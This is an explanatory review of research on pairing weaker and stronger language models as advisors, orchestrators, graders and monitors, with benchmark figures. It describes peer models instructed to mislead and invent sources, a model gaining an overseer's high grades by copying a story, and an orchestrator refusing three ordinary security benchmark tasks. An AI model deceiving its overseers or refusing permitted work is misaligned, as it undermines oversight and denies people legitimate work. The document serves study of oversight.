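# Whether a stronger supervisor model improves or undermines a weaker AI system's performance

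## How a stronger model can affect a weaker one, and how the effect is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, differ widely in ability and price, and developers increasingly run several together. Often a cheap model does most of the work while a more capable one advises it, plans for it, grades its answers or monitors it. Researchers disagree about how this affects the weaker model. It may perform better, but it may also abandon correct answers, fail to use advice that would have helped, or perform worse once the help is removed than if it had never received any.

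A developer might ask a cheap coding model to fix a bug. The model reads the files, edits them and runs the tests. If the tests keep failing, it sends the record of its work to an expensive model, which replies with a paragraph of guidance, and the cheap model continues from there. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a commercial version, in which the company's Opus model advises its cheaper Sonnet or Haiku. In such a pair, the cheap model is called the executor and the expensive one the advisor. "Supervisor" is a broader term for any model that advises, directs, corrects, grades or watches another, and the supervisor is usually the more capable of the two.

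### Five kinds of contact

Under *advice*, the stronger model only offers guidance, which the weaker model can disregard. GitHub's Rubber Duck works this way. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026), a coding agent running on a Claude model gets a short list of concerns from GPT-5.4, a model from a different developer. These concerns can include unfounded assumptions, overlooked edge cases, and conflicts with the rest of the code.

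In *direction*, the stronger model makes the decisions, planning the work and assigning its parts. Xataka's *Google tiene una idea para que programar con IA gaste menos* describes Google's Orchestrator, a coding-tool feature in which one of the larger Gemini 4 models plans the strategy and a smaller one carries it out, handing control back when it gets stuck. The same two models can be arranged either way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* explains that Anthropic's Sonnet 5 can do the job and consult Fable 5 about once per task, or Fable 5 can plan the job and delegate it to several Sonnet 5 workers.

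*Display of a peer's answer* gives the weaker model much less information. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), a model answers a multiple-choice question, reads the answers of six simulated peers, and answers again. The peers give no reasons and have no power over the model, though in some runs one has a label such as "team leader".

*Grading during training* changes the weaker model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so that outputs with high grades become more likely and outputs with low grades become less likely. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard form, in which human evaluators give the grades. A stronger model can take their place, and the weaker model doesn't need to read anything the grader writes.

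With *observation alone*, the weaker model receives only a sign that its work will be observed, such as a line in its instructions about a larger model that will review the work. It gets no advice, answer or grade.

### Three meanings of performance

The claim that a supervisor "improves performance" can refer to any of three measures, and people often confuse them. The narrowest is the accuracy of the weaker model's own answer after contact with the supervisor, which Qu and colleagues measure by asking the same model the same question twice. Product announcements usually report the score of the pair. In the coding example, that score records whether the bug is gone, regardless of which model worked out the fix. If the advisor's message contains the fix and the executor copies it, the pair's score rises even though the executor did not solve the problem.

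The remaining measure is the weaker model's score when it later works alone on new tasks. The model is dependent if this score is lower than it would have been had the model never had a supervisor, so measuring dependence requires a comparison with an otherwise identical model that never had one.

A supervisor can greatly change how well a weaker model performs with help without changing how well it later performs alone. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains for pairs in which a separate controller learns when the weaker model should consult the stronger one. Neither model's parameters change, so the weaker model performs a new task no differently than before if it has no advisor and no record of past advice. The supervisor has a lasting effect, good or bad, only if the weaker model is trained on the supervisor's grades or outputs, or rereads stored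 notes.

### The arithmetic of revision

Take a set of questions with known answers, and let the weaker model answer each one before and after contact. Call its solo accuracy *a*. Let *d* be the rate of harmful revision, the share of its right answers that turn wrong, and *r* the rate of beneficial revision, the share of its wrong answers that turn right. Then:

accuracy after contact = *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

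This is arithmetic, so it holds whatever causes the revisions. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives it for models that revise their own answers without outside help, and it applies unchanged to supervised revision.

Suppose that after contact with a stronger model, a weaker one corrects half of its wrong answers (*r* = 0.5) and loses a tenth of its right ones (*d* = 0.1). On 100 questions, a model with 60% accuracy corrects 20 of its 40 wrong answers and loses 6 of its 60 right ones, so it finishes at 74%. A model with 90% accuracy corrects 5 of its 10 wrong answers and loses 9 of its 90 right ones, so it falls to 86%. The same rates therefore help the first model and harm the second. If *d* rises to 0.4, the 60% model loses 24 right answers, still corrects 20 wrong ones, and drops to 56%.

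Contact with the stronger model raises the weaker model's accuracy only if its solo accuracy is below *r*/(*r* + *d*), which is 83% in the first example and 56% when *d* rises to 0.4. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves the same threshold for groups of models that exchange answers over several rounds. If the two rates stay constant, accuracy moves closer to the threshold each round. In the first example, a model that starts at 60% rises to 74%, then about 80%, then 82%, while one that starts at 90% falls towards 83%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same kind of limit for a single model that keeps revising its answer. Constant rates are a strong assumption, though, because the errors that survive one round of correction are probably the harder ones.

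Yang and colleagues found that asking 2024 models each question a second time, with no supervisor involved, could raise or lower their accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B-Instruct rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones (3.2% against 8.3%), but it had few wrong answers to correct and corrected a smaller share of them. Because some answers change whenever a model gets a second try, only revisions beyond that background rate can be attributed to a supervisor.

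Even the two rates can mislead if the grading program cannot extract an answer from a reply and counts it as wrong. A model that reached the right answer but ran out of space, then stated it readably on the second try, would appear to have corrected itself. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separated changes in readability from real changes of answer in self-revision. In 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common enough to matter, changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes of answer did. In a smaller check on two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, accuracy appeared to rise by up to 27.5 points, but changed answers produced no net gain.

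### Why deference is not a loss in itself

Deference means changing one's answer towards another model's answer. In the extreme case, a weaker model always adopts the supervisor's answer. Then 1 − *d* is the supervisor's accuracy on the questions the weaker model first got right, and *r* is the supervisor's accuracy on those the weaker model first got wrong. The formula averages the two, weighted by the share of questions in each group, so the result is exactly the supervisor's overall accuracy.

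Suppose the weaker model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the supervisor answers 90 correctly (57 of those 60 and 33 of the other 40). If the weaker model always defers, it loses 3 correct answers to harmful revisions but gains 33, which raises its score from 60% to 90%. Perfect independent judgment could add at most the 3 questions that only the weaker model had right, and that margin tends to shrink as the supervisor improves.

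A model that defers to its supervisor adopts the supervisor's errors as well as its correct answers, and an experimenter can introduce those errors deliberately. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier experiments in which a "consultant" model had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so anyone who always deferred to it would score about 50%. Recchia and colleagues instead gave human participants GPT-4's actual answers to questions it got right 75% of the time. Always deferring would then score 75%, and any more sophisticated procedure has to beat that. An experiment that fixes how often the supervisor is wrong can show how readily a model defers, but it can't by itself show how much deference would harm performance under a supervisor of ordinary reliability.

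### Performance gap recovered

To express how far help carries a weaker model towards a stronger one, researchers often report the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (score of the pair − weaker model alone) / (stronger model alone − weaker model alone)

A value of 0 means that the pair does no better than the weaker model, and 1 means that it matches the stronger one. Burns and colleagues introduced the measure for the reverse situation, to see how much of a strong model's ability it shows after training on a weak model's labels. Sowietzki and colleagues apply it to a weaker executor with a stronger advisor. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, their executor (Gemini 3 Flash) solved 18.0% alone, their advisor (Gemini 3.1 Pro) solved 62.0% alone, and the pair solved 48.0%. The pair therefore closed 30 points of the 44-point gap between the two models, or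 68%.

The assisted model's score as a percentage of the stronger model's score differs from performance gap recovered because it includes what the weaker model can do alone. The Decoder reports Anthropic's figure that Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as advisor reaches about 92% of Fable 5's solo performance on a coding benchmark. Without Sonnet 5's solo score, readers can't tell how much the advice contributed. In a customer-service test by Sowietzki and colleagues, the executor alone scored 72.5% and the advisor alone 98.3%, so the executor reached 74% of the advisor's score without help, while recovering none of the performance gap.

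A large fraction of the gap recovered can still be a small improvement if the gap itself is small. GitHub reports that Rubber Duck closes 74.7% of the gap between Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, but Help Net Security reports that the gain over Sonnet alone was 3.8% on longer tasks that span three or more files. GPT-5.4, not Opus, gave the advice in that test, so the 74.7% shows where Sonnet with GPT-5.4's advice scored relative to Sonnet and Opus alone. It does not measure how much of GPT-5.4's ability carried over to Sonnet.

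### Controls for a fair test

Every exchange between models uses extra computation, and a model working alone often does better with more computation too. A fair test therefore needs a *solo baseline with equal computation*. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies of systems in which models communicate. In 123 comparisons such a system beat a single run of one model, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared against a baseline that combined several independent answers, usually by majority vote. Most of those 53 gains over a single run were already within statistical noise, and six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so the proportion is weak evidence about the whole literature. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, compared with 67.0% for a single run and 74.7% for a vote over five separate answers.

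Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with multi-agent systems on equal budgets of reasoning text, using Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models. A single agent matched or beat the multi-agent systems at every budget except the smallest. Their theoretical explanation is that messages agents derive from a context cannot hold more information about the answer than the context does. This argument suits copies of one model, but a stronger supervisor brings knowledge from its own training that the weaker model's context may not contain. The result therefore supports holding reasoning text equal when measuring a supervisor's effect, but it doesn't predict how supervised pairs will perform under that control.

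Equal computation is also hard to define when one model costs several times as much per word as the other. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, researchers declare in advance which resource they are matching (reasoning text, total text, money, time, number of samples or tool calls) and credit a gain only against a baseline that used at least as much of it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter control, giving each model the same question for the same number of rounds with the other models' replies removed. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested placebo messages taken from unrelated questions. On a task that split the evidence among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, debate scored 18.2%, above the estimate for voting without communication, but copies that read placebo messages scored 24.8%.

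*An advisor of equal strength* tests whether the gain depends on the supervisor's greater ability. A copy of the weaker model acts as the advisor, with the same instructions and the same number of calls, which shows how much of the gain any second opinion would have produced. Greater ability may not be necessary, since small advisors have also produced gains. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) reports that a small advisor, trained on the executor's past failures, raised a leading financial-research agent's score from 52.9% to 56.6%. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters learned to advise one with 7 billion, which gave most of the improvement that training the larger model directly would have given.

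The test also needs a score for *the stronger model alone*. Without it, researchers can't measure how much of the performance gap the pair recovers or tell whether the pair beats complete deference to the stronger model. Pairs often do not. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, in which the combination did worse on average than the better partner alone. A pair that scores lower than its stronger member may still be worth running because it is cheaper. Sowietzki and colleagues make this case for their pair, which scored 48.0% on SWE-bench Verified at less than half the cost of the advisor alone, which scored 62.0%.

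### Scalable oversight and the three positions

Sometimes the weaker party supervises the stronger one. Scalable oversight is research on how a judge, either a person or a trusted model, can supervise systems whose work it cannot fully check by itself. Its methods include having models criticize each other's outputs or argue opposite sides before the judge. The judge has the formal authority, but reading a stronger model's arguments can change its answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong, just as a stronger supervisor can change a weaker model's answers.

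Researchers and developers hold three positions on how a stronger supervisor affects a weaker model. The first is that it raises performance, because it corrects more wrong answers than it causes and supplies plans the weaker model could not have made. The second is that it weakens independent judgment, so that models abandon right answers when a confident or high-ranking source disagrees, and may do worse once the help stops. The third is that weaker models defer too little and keep wrong answers after the stronger model has told them what to change.

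## The view that a stronger supervisor raises performance

Developers who pair a cheap model with an expensive one argue that the steps of a long task differ greatly in difficulty. A coding agent spends most of its time opening files, running commands and making edits that follow from earlier decisions. Success depends on a few decisions, such as where the fault lies, which repair to attempt and whether the repair works. If a weak model handles the routine steps almost as well as a strong one, the strong model only needs to make those decisions. Anthropic's product documentation, *Advisor tool*, recommends this arrangement for work in which most steps are mechanical but a good plan is crucial. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* says the weaker model typically consults the stronger one before committing to an approach, when an error keeps recurring, and before declaring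 the task complete.

A stronger model can raise the success rate substantially by making only a few decisions. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A weaker model gets each of 47 routine steps right 99.9% of the time and each of three hard decisions right 70% of the time. It completes 0.999⁴⁷ × 0.7³ of such tasks, or about 33%. If a stronger model makes the three decisions and gets each right 90% of the time, the rate rises to about 70%. If the stronger model also did all the routine work without a mistake, the rate would rise only to 73%.

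The result depends on routine steps being almost free of error. If the cheap model fails 2% of them, the same advice raises its success rate from 13% to only 28%, because 61% of tasks contain at least one failed routine step. The calculation also assumes that the cheap model consults its advisor at the right moments and follows the advice.

### How Anthropic's advisor tool works

Anthropic released its advisor tool in April 2026. A developer adds the tool to a request, chooses the advisor model and can limit the number of consultations. The executor runs the whole task, from reading files and calling tools to writing the final answer, and decides when to call the advisor. The call requests advice without including a question, and the system discards anything the executor adds to it.

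Anthropic's servers then send the advisor the executor's transcript, which includes the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, all earlier messages and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn. Anthropic gives the advisor separate instructions. The advisor may reason before replying, but the server passes on only the advice. Anthropic says this advice is a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, and is typically 400 to 700 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

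The advisor cannot call tools, so it can't open a file that the executor didn't read. It also writes nothing for the user. Once the advice arrives, the executor resumes work. For coding tasks, Anthropic suggests instructing the executor to give the advice serious weight, but to depart from it if a recommended step fails or a primary source contradicts a specific claim. Anthropic also suggests instructing the executor to consult the advisor again before switching if its own evidence conflicts with the advice.

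### What the advisor tool's results show

The largest gain in the launch announcement was on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent web searching to answer. Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its advisor. Chance variation on that many questions is only a point or two, so it doesn't explain the improvement on this benchmark. The pair scored 29% lower than the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 alone but cost 85% less per task.

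Sonnet 4.6 gained much less from the same advisor. On SWE-bench Multilingual, 300 software problems in nine programming languages, its average score over five trials rose by 2.7 percentage points, or about eight problems, while the cost per task fell by 11.9%. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet with an advisor scored higher and cost less on BrowseComp and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

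These are Anthropic's own tests, and the coding comparison changed more than whether Sonnet had an advisor. Sonnet alone ran with adaptive thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts. With the advisor, Sonnet ran with thinking turned off and followed instructions Anthropic had written for that setup. The extra reasoning may have favored the solo model and the instructions may have favored the pair, so the 2.7-point difference does not isolate the effect of the advice. Turning off thinking also reduces the amount of text the model generates, which could account for part of the lower cost.

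The Haiku comparison is cleaner, because thinking was off in every BrowseComp run and Haiku received no special instructions for using the advisor. But when Haiku ran alone, it got no extra computation to match the advisor's, and Opus 4.6 was the only advisor, so the test had no control with an advisor of equal strength. Developers can't run that control on Haiku 4.5 with this tool, because Anthropic accepts only Sonnet 4.6 or more capable models as advisors. They could run it with a larger executor, since Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 can advise each other.

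Some evidence suggests that the difference in ability matters. Anthropic tells developers that the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's. Sowietzki and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that the Gemini pair described above also recovered 44% of the performance gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 81% in customer service. However, their executor ran at low reasoning effort and their advisor at high effort, so the gains combine the effects of a stronger model and more reasoning.

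A developer considering an advisor should also consider using the stronger model directly at a lower effort setting. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, recommends that Anthropic's customers test this option. On one set of customer-support tickets, Opus 5 at low effort reached 98.9% accuracy for 2.6 cents a ticket. Sonnet 5 at low effort cost 1 cent a ticket but reached only 88.9%. An automated search then used Sonnet's failures to add rules to its instructions, which raised its accuracy to 98.9% without increasing the cost. That score comes from the tickets used to improve the instructions, and the final version scored 90.5% on 14 tickets that were not used in the search. Still, the example shows that revising the instructions once can sometimes close a gap that a developer might otherwise pay for an advisor to close on every task.

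### Directing the work instead of advising on it

Researchers call a supervisor that directs other models an orchestrator or manager. The argument for using a strong one assumes that work can be divided into decisions, which the supervisor makes, and routine tasks, which weaker models carry out.

Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, tested whether a stronger supervisor raises performance on 200 real software faults from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the manager and GPT-5-mini was the worker. The manager had no access to the code. It read the fault report, assigned two or three investigations ("find this function and report what it does"), and read the written findings. After up to three rounds of investigation, it wrote a plan with specific changes. The worker then edited the code, and the manager approved the result or asked for a revision, with up to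 three attempts allowed.

GPT-5-mini solved 51% of the faults alone and 62% under Sonnet's management. Sonnet alone solved 60%, four fewer faults than the managed team, which is too small a difference to matter. The managed team used about 6,600 Sonnet input and output tokens per fault, compared with about 30,000 when Sonnet worked alone, but it also used about 60,000 tokens of the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

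Liu isolated the effect of the manager's strength by also having GPT-5-mini manage a copy of itself. On a subset of 50 faults, GPT-5-mini solved 22 alone, 21 when another copy managed it, and 32 when Sonnet managed it. Both teams followed the same procedure, so extra rounds of planning and review cannot explain the 11 additional solutions. The sample is small, and the two models come from different developers, so Sonnet may have contributed different knowledge as well as greater ability. Still, this is better evidence for the value of a stronger supervisor than the advisor tool's launch figures, because it includes a control in which the supervisor was no stronger than the worker.

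The form of supervision also mattered. When Sonnet only reviewed finished work and sent back comments, the team solved 53%, barely more than GPT-5-mini alone. This version used about 3,000 Sonnet tokens per fault, less than half as many as the full procedure, so the two versions also differed in how much help Sonnet gave. Still, the result suggests that Sonnet helped most before GPT-5-mini wrote any code, by deciding what to investigate and what to change.

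Liu also found that the worker needed some freedom. Strict orders on the first attempt caused failures when the manager made false assumptions about code it had never seen. Loose guidance on every attempt let the worker drift away from correct plans. In the final design, the worker can adapt the plan on the first attempt but is told to strictly follow the corrections the manager makes after seeing what went wrong.

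A commercial test also supports this view. The coding-tool company Blackbox AI reports that GLM-5.2 scored 58.4 alone on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 69.7 with Opus 4.8 as orchestrator. The gains reportedly disappeared when a cheaper model took over as orchestrator, which would again tie the improvement to the supervisor's strength. However, Blackbox AI promotes the kind of system it was testing.

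### Size, reasoning and central control

Other orchestration experiments are less clear evidence for strong supervisors. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of Qwen3 models. An orchestrator with 8 or 32 billion parameters split each question into parts and passed them to sub-agents with 1.7, 8 or 32 billion parameters, which searched the web, ran code or read files. The main comparison used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that require such tools.

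When the 8-billion-parameter orchestrator could reason before acting, the team scored 23.0% with the smallest and middle-sized sub-agents and 23.6% with the largest, a difference of one question. Without that reasoning, the scores were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%, from smallest to largest. The orchestrator's reasoning almost tripled the score of the team with the weakest sub-agents and removed nearly all the disadvantage of their small size. This fits the claim that a supervisor's good decisions can make up for weak execution by its sub-agents.

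The orchestrator may not need to be a larger model. With reasoning enabled throughout and 8-billion-parameter sub-agents, the smaller orchestrator scored 24.8% on GAIA and the larger one 21.2%. Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator's capacity mainly determines the team's performance, but in the GAIA results the benefit comes from its reasoning, with little sign of a benefit from its size. They varied the two separately, so their experiment isolates the effect of size and shows that a fourfold increase can make no useful difference.

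Even the benefit of having sub-agents is uncertain. A single 8-billion-parameter model with the same tools and its reasoning turned on scored 21.8% on GAIA, only two questions below the team of the same size, which scored 23.0%. The team did much better on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 55% against the single model's 40%. But the orchestrator had stopped calling its sub-agents on those problems and was solving them itself. Without its structured memory, which stores an analysis of the question and intermediate results, the team's AIME score fell to 36.7%. The gain therefore appears to come from the structured memory rather than from supervising other models.

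Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, holding tools, instructions and computation equal. Depending on the task and the team's design, teams scored from 81% above the single agent to 70% below it, in relative terms. The best result came from teams with a central coordinator working on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on planning problems in which each step depended on earlier ones.

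A central coordinator also limited the spread of mistakes. By the study's measure, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams in which a coordinator checked the agents' work. This comparison shows the effect of central checking, but not of the checker's strength. Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent scores above about 45%. Their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance on held-out data, so the threshold is only a rough guide. Liu's result conflicts with it, since GPT-5-mini solved 51% of its faults alone and still gained 11 points from a stronger manager.

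An orchestrator can also prevent a capable model from completing tasks. The software firm Quesma entered a team of four Claude models on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard. The team solved 78% of the tasks and came seventh, but under the orchestrator's direction it refused three security tasks. Quesma also did a control run in which Claude received the tasks directly. Counting those results would have raised the score to 80.5% and put the entry third.

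### Cases where the stronger planner gave worse results

Replacing a planner with a more capable one can make the team perform worse. In *DCAS* (2026), a team whose executor had 30 billion parameters scored 57.8% with plans from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, but only 54.2% to 56.0% with plans from the more capable Opus 4.5. One proposed explanation is that Opus's plans left out reasoning the executor couldn't do itself, while Sonnet's spelled out the steps. The other is that the surrounding software, Claude Code, suited Sonnet better because developers mostly use it with models of Sonnet's class. The study does not separate the two explanations.

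*AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026), which tested every pairing of nine planners and nine solvers, reports a much larger reversal. With the small model Ministral 3 8B as solver, accuracy was 64.9% when Ministral also did the planning and 32.0% when Opus 4.6 did. The best planner for Ministral was Claude 3 Haiku, an old and inexpensive model, at 66.0%. These comparisons isolate the planner, because the solver and the procedure stayed the same. Opus's lower result as planner is more likely due to a mismatch between its plans and what Ministral needed than to a weaker understanding of the tasks, since accuracy reached 74.3%, the best of all 81 pairings, with Opus as solver and Ministral as planner.

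The two results also show that planning is not always the part of a task that most affects performance. In Liu's experiment, diagnosing a fault was harder than typing the repair, so a strong manager helped. The AgentOpt pipeline worked best with the strongest model as the solver. Liu cites earlier research in which weaker orchestrators directing stronger sub-agents outperformed teams of identical models by 31% on certain benchmarks. The original argument holds in a narrower form. A stronger model raises performance when it does the part of the task that the weaker model cannot do and the weaker model can use its output.

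Fitting the advice to the executor may be as important as the advisor's general ability. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* trained a small advisor on advice written by a teacher model, then chose among versions of the advisor by how much each improved the executor's score, not by how closely it copied the teacher. Such an advisor can be weaker than a leading model at the task itself and still have knowledge that the executor lacks.

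### The theoretical case for a more capable overseer

An older argument, developed by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano in the mid-2010s, concerns a supervisor that trains a model rather than helps it with a particular task. If the supervisor grading a model's outputs understands the work less well than the model does, some outputs will earn high grades only because the supervisor misses their flaws, and training will make such outputs more common. A more capable supervisor catches more of these flaws, so its grades better reflect the quality the developers want.

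Such an overseer is hard to find for the most capable model in existence. Christiano proposes building one from the model itself, a method called iterated amplification. A person divides a hard question into easier ones, gives those to several copies of the current model and combines their answers. The person and the copies together should answer better than one copy could. The developers then train a new model to give the combined system's answers directly, and repeat the process with copies of the new model. In every round, the overseer is supposed to be more capable than the model being trained, even though no single stronger model exists.

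In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tried the procedure in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They used algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a simple program divided up the questions instead of a person. The model learned to solve the problems without receiving correct answers to the full questions. This supports the idea for problems that we already know how to divide. For open-ended work, someone first has to show that people can divide the questions without losing what makes them hard, and that small errors do not build up over many rounds.

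Greater ability also does not solve what Christiano called the informed oversight problem. An overseer may judge outputs well in general and still not know why the model produced a particular one. Suppose a model is asked to write an original story and copies one from an obscure book. An overseer who writes better stories than the model, but has never seen that book, might give the copy a high grade. Copying a story is easier than proving that it is original. To grade the story correctly, the overseer needs the information the model has about where it came from.

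Christiano's suggested remedies include giving the overseer access to the model's internal computations and training the model to provide evidence about how it reached its output. Anthropic's advisor has partial access of this kind, since it reads the executor's tool calls, their results and the executor's intermediate text. That record would reveal a story copied from a web page the executor had opened, but not necessarily one memorized during training.

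## The view that a stronger supervisor weakens independent judgment

A more capable overseer can still lack the information it needs to judge a weaker model's work. A weaker model receiving advice may have all the relevant facts but be unable to tell whether the stronger model reasoned correctly from them. A model that could reliably find the flaw in a long diagnosis of a software fault could probably have produced much of the diagnosis itself.

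According to this view, the weaker model judges advice by features it can recognize, such as fluency, detail, confidence and apparent logic. These features often accompany good reasoning, but a capable model can also produce them in support of a wrong answer, and its mistakes become more convincing as it becomes more capable. A weaker model that began with the right answer then gives it up. The error also becomes harder to notice, because a user who sees the two models agree may take this as confirmation, although only one of them did the reasoning.

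*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) models a judge that starts with some odds on an answer and adjusts them after reading each argument. The adjustment depends on the probability of seeing that argument if the answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong. Suppose a weaker model is 70% confident in its own correct answer, which is odds of 7 to 3, and its supervisor sends a polished argument against that answer. If the supervisor could write an equally polished argument for either side, the ratio is 1, and the polish should not change the odds. If the weaker model instead treats such arguments as five times as likely to support true claims as false ones, the odds fall to 7 to 15, and its confidence in the right answer drops to 32%.

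Deferring to a reliable supervisor usually improves the weaker model's results, so the argument is convincing only when the supervisor's writing persuades the weaker model more than the supervisor's record justifies. It is much less convincing when the weaker model can check the advice against something else, as when a coding agent can run the tests.

### Misleading peers of different sizes

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more capable models are better at misleading another model. A "representative" model read a question, the answer options and the replies of five peers, each with an answer and a short justification, and then gave the final answer. Honest peers answered the question. Misleading peers had instructions to argue for a particular wrong option as persuasively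 as they could, and some of the instructions allowed them to invent sources.

The questions came from three benchmarks. BBQ tests for social stereotypes with short stories about people. Some stories contain the answer, and in the others the right answer is that nobody can tell. MMLU-Pro consists of difficult exam questions, here with ten options each. MetaTool tests whether a model can identify requests that need an external tool and choose a suitable one from ten. The models, including Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, date from 2024 and 2025.

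When GPT-4o filled every role, its accuracy on the science and engineering questions in MMLU-Pro fell from 53.8% with five honest peers to 47.8% when two of the five were misleading, 41.2% with three and 19.5% with all five.

Ko and colleagues varied ability by keeping a 7-billion-parameter representative (Qwen2.5 7B) and switching its misleading peers to the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. The remaining peers were honest copies of the representative. The table gives the representative's accuracy in percent.

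| Task | One misleading 7B peer | One misleading 14B peer | Three misleading 7B peers | Three misleading 14B peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 88.9 | 87.2 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 38.8 | 37.6 | 29.9 | 22.6 |
| MetaTool, whether a tool is needed | 57.8 | 56.4 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| MetaTool, which tool | 73.8 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 61.4 |

Misleading peers did more damage on every task when they were larger models. When three of the five peers were misleading, larger ones lowered the representative's score by 5 to 18 points more than smaller ones did. When only one was misleading, the difference was 1 or 2 points on three of the tasks and 6 points on choosing a tool.

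These results fit the argument, but they don't show that ability was the cause. The 14B model did more damage as a peer than the 7B model, even though it was worse at choosing a tool alone (right about 69% of the time, compared with about 75%). It may have written better arguments, or it may have more closely followed the instruction to mislead. Three GPT-4o peers also did less damage than three Qwen2.5 14B peers on every task except BBQ. Ko and colleagues suggest that a model is more easily persuaded by models from its own family.

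The BBQ results also count against the claim that the representative could not check its peers' answers. On questions about race where the story contained the answer, replacing three 7B misleaders with 14B ones lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 65.2%. Accuracy hardly changed (79.2% and 80.0%) where the story did not contain the answer. Questions about gender showed the same pattern. The extra damage thus came entirely from questions that the representative could have settled by rereading a few sentences, and it answered most of these correctly when alone. It could have checked its peers' answers but often went along with them anyway.

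Ko and colleagues also describe a case in which one stronger dissenter outweighed four correct peers. In the story, a neighbor supports a transgender man who has recently received a mental health diagnosis, and the question is who does *not* have such a diagnosis. Four honest 7B peers chose the neighbor, which matches the answer key. A misleading 14B peer argued for "unknown", and the 7B representative agreed, explaining that the story contains no information about the neighbor's mental health. That explanation is sound in strictly logical terms, because the neighbor might also have a diagnosis. The case may therefore show a model following a reasonable argument against a questionable answer key. The averages in the table are better evidence, and they suggest that a lone dissenter changes few answers.

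Longer arguments made a single misleading peer more influential on some tasks. When the peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, a 14B representative's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.9% on gender questions whose story contained the answer, but its MMLU-Pro scores barely changed.

The representative was probably more compliant because its instructions were to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and, except in the case studies, not to explain its choice. A model that works through the problem first might resist better. Ko and colleagues tested this with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, as the representative and GPT-4o as the peers. Reasoning protected o4-mini from a misleading minority but not from a majority. On race questions with no answer in the story, it scored 98.6% against two misleading peers, 66.8% against three and 27.8% against five.

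An executor that consults one advisor never faces a majority, so the largest losses in this experiment may not carry over to it. It also has no honest peers to contradict the advisor, which could make a single wrong message more harmful than it was here. More importantly, developers don't instruct their advisors to mislead. An ordinary supervisor's mistakes are unintentional, and some will come with visible gaps or expressions of doubt that a model instructed to persuade would leave out.

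### Wrong majorities in logic puzzles

In multi-agent debate, several models exchange answers and reasons over one or more rounds and may revise their answers. No participant has to be dishonest, so debate is closer to ordinary advice. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studied it with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Each player makes a statement, and the solver has to work out every player's role. Three models first proposed complete solutions, then debated each player's role in turn. They could revise their solutions after each discussion, and they voted at the end. Most of the models were small, inexpensive ones from 2025.

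Models that began a round in a majority with the right answer kept it more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended the round with the right answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the weakest models, did so in only 3.6%. Wu and colleagues conclude that weaker models can defer to the consensus instead of engaging with the evidence.

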